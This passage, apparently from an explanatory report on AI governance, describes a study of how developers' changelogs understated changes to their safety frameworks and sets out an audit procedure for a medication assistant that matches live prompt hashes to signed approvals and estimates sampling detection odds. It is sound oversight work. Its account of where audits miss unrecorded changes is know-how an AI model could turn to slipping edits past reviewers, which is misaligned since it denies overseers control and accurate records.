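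The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements without a second human coder. Codes from two further Claude models often differed from the final codes on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. They matched much more closely on which changes the account had missed completely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the two rates to 20% and 49%. The study can't show that anyone meant to hide changes, because people who write changelogs may simply remember the additions they worked on.

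Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. California requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, is more complete. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. The medication assistant's owner should attach a redline and a list of changes whenever she revises the review tiers or the approval rules.

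### Checking that people followed the procedure

In HITRUST's example test, the assessor samples change records and confirms that each includes testing and approval before deployment. This can catch a careless review, but it would miss changes that nobody recorded, such as the 2025 edits to Grok's prompt. HITRUST also suggests measuring how many models received undocumented changes, which requires the auditor to start from the live system instead of the change log.

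For the medication assistant, the auditor takes the list of configurations from the server logs rather than letting the team choose them. Suppose the logs show 131 different hashes over six months. For each, the auditor looks for an approval of that exact hash, signed before it went live, and finds 130. The remaining hash is for the configuration with the unapproved 80-word limit. The auditor should look for an incident record for it and ask why someone in customer support could edit the live prompt.

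Software can compare every hash in this way. If a company has no hashes, the auditor has to sample the changes by hand. When a share *q* of live changes has no approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 5% of changes are unapproved, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but that chance falls to 45% if only 1% are unapproved.

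Hashes cover only the configuration, and an exemption may depend on a label attached to certain messages, as Anthropic's did. The auditor should therefore also repeat the classifier test on each route. The supplier's changelog is another independent list. For each new model version on it, the auditor should find either a review or a pinned model name that kept the old version in place.

The auditor then works in the opposite direction, from approvals to the live system, to look for changes that people approved but never finished. One server may lack the new version, as at Knight Capital, or a temporary exemption may still be in force after its expiry date. For the word limit, the auditor checks that the running prompt contains the approved sentence, including the exception for warnings and dose intervals. The auditor also asks a support worker for the copy of the instructions they use. If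 that copy still describes 250-word answers, the change record should still be open.

Complete signatures don't show that the reviews were good, since Bayer's checklists were complete too. For a few changes, the auditor should rerun part of the test, read some of the failures and ask the approver what would have made them refuse.

The auditor also has to judge each change by the rules in force when it was made, so they need every old version of the procedure. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework had a changelog covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts from its website. Outsiders could read Anthropic's description of the changes but couldn't check it against those texts.
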